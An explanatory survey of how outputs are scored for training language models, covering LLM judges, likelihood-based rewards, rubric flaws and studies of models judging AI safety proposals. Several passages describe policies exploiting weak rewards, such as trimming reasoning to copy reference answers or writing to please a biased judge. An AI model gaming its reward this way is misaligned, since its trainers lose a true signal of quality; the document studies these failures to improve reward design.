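Many questions can be answered correctly in too many ways for a simple program to check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematics questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Across many college subjects, the figure was 45.4%. They therefore gave a language model the question, an expert's reference answer and the end of a new answer, and asked it to output 1 if the new answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

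A judge of this kind can also give a score between 0 and 1, using the probability it assigns to "1" as the next token. If that probability is 80%, the score is 0.8. The reference answer makes the job much easier, because the judge only has to compare two answers instead of finding any mistake itself. On this task, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.86 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement).

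Su and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on different rewards and compared the results in mathematics:

| Reward used in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 43.4% |
| 1 if the reply contains the reference answer | 57.2% |
| Share of words in common with the reference answer | 41.7% |
| Verdict of a judge with 7 billion parameters | 58.8% |
| Verdict of a judge with 72 billion parameters | 62.7% |

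Rewarding shared words made the policy worse overall, presumably because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. The larger judge gave the best result of the five, but the same 72-billion-parameter model also marked the final test, so its marks may have favoured the policy trained on its rewards.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a model without using a judge. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. The logarithm matters for long answers because their probabilities are close to 0. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole answer is about 10^−30. Raising each token's probability to 55% makes it about 10^−26, which is still practically 0 as a reward, but the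 natural logarithm rises from −69 to −60.

On questions with short, checkable answers, this reward did as well as or better than ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. On long answers, such as proofs written in words, it only matched plain training on the reference answers. The model also cut its reasoning down to almost nothing. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the reasoning longer, performance fell, so for long answers the reward did little more than train the model to copy the reference answers.

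### Scoring with a rubric

Where there is no reference answer, a person can write a rubric, a list of criteria against which a judge scores an output. A simple way to combine the criteria is a weighted average:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the output meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Somebody has to choose the weights, as with the costs in emergency triage.

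A rubric can give most of the marks to a proof that fails. For the standard proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, a rubric might give 2 points for assuming that the fraction is in its lowest terms, 3 for showing that the top number is even, 3 for showing that the bottom number is even, and 2 for concluding that this is a contradiction. A proof that leaves out the assumption but meets the other criteria scores 8 out of 10. But without the assumption there is no contradiction, because the top and bottom of a fraction such as 2/4 can both be even. Giving 0 whenever a proof misses an essential criterion would solve this, but the rubric's author has to know which criteria are essential.

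Judges can also apply the same criterion differently. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) had three language models read the same answers from chat assistants and flag any that refused the request, warned of danger or told the user to be careful. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 48.8% of the answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 26.2%. The researchers had predicted that every pair would agree on at least 85% of answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77%.

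Almost all of this disagreement came from answers that GPT flagged and Claude did not. The two judges' rates differ by 22.6 percentage points, so they could have agreed on at most 77.4% of answers, and they nearly reached that limit. They seem to have ranked the answers in much the same way but used different thresholds for flagging them. More precise wording might reduce this kind of disagreement, but it would help less if the judges disagreed about which answers were more cautious.

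### Judging research proposals

Outputs are hardest to score when experts disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time safety researcher).

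At first, researchers agreed with each other about which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised judgements that researchers were strongly confident in.

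Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these labels. The estimate is rough because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, agreement was 83%.

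Models did clearly worse, with accuracy ranging from about 41% to 60%. Only the best, Claude Fable 5, was above chance, and only narrowly. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Giving models the researchers' rubric helped most of them, but adding examples of the researchers' judgements helped only some. Models often derived simple rules of thumb from the examples, such as checking which techniques particular researchers liked.

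A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but the other models tested did not improve consistently with more effort.

Engineering decisions can be as hard to judge. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) presents *Taste-Bench*, a set of choices that arise during long projects. Fourteen models averaged about 51% on both types of research choice, but 58% on one type of engineering choice and 36% on the other.

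In the study of research proposals, changing the order of two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, against the rubric's instructions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs written for different questions, so it apparently got most of the 18 pairs written for the same question wrong. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A model trained on rewards from such a judge would learn to write proposals that stick closely to the question, whether or not they were worth carrying out.
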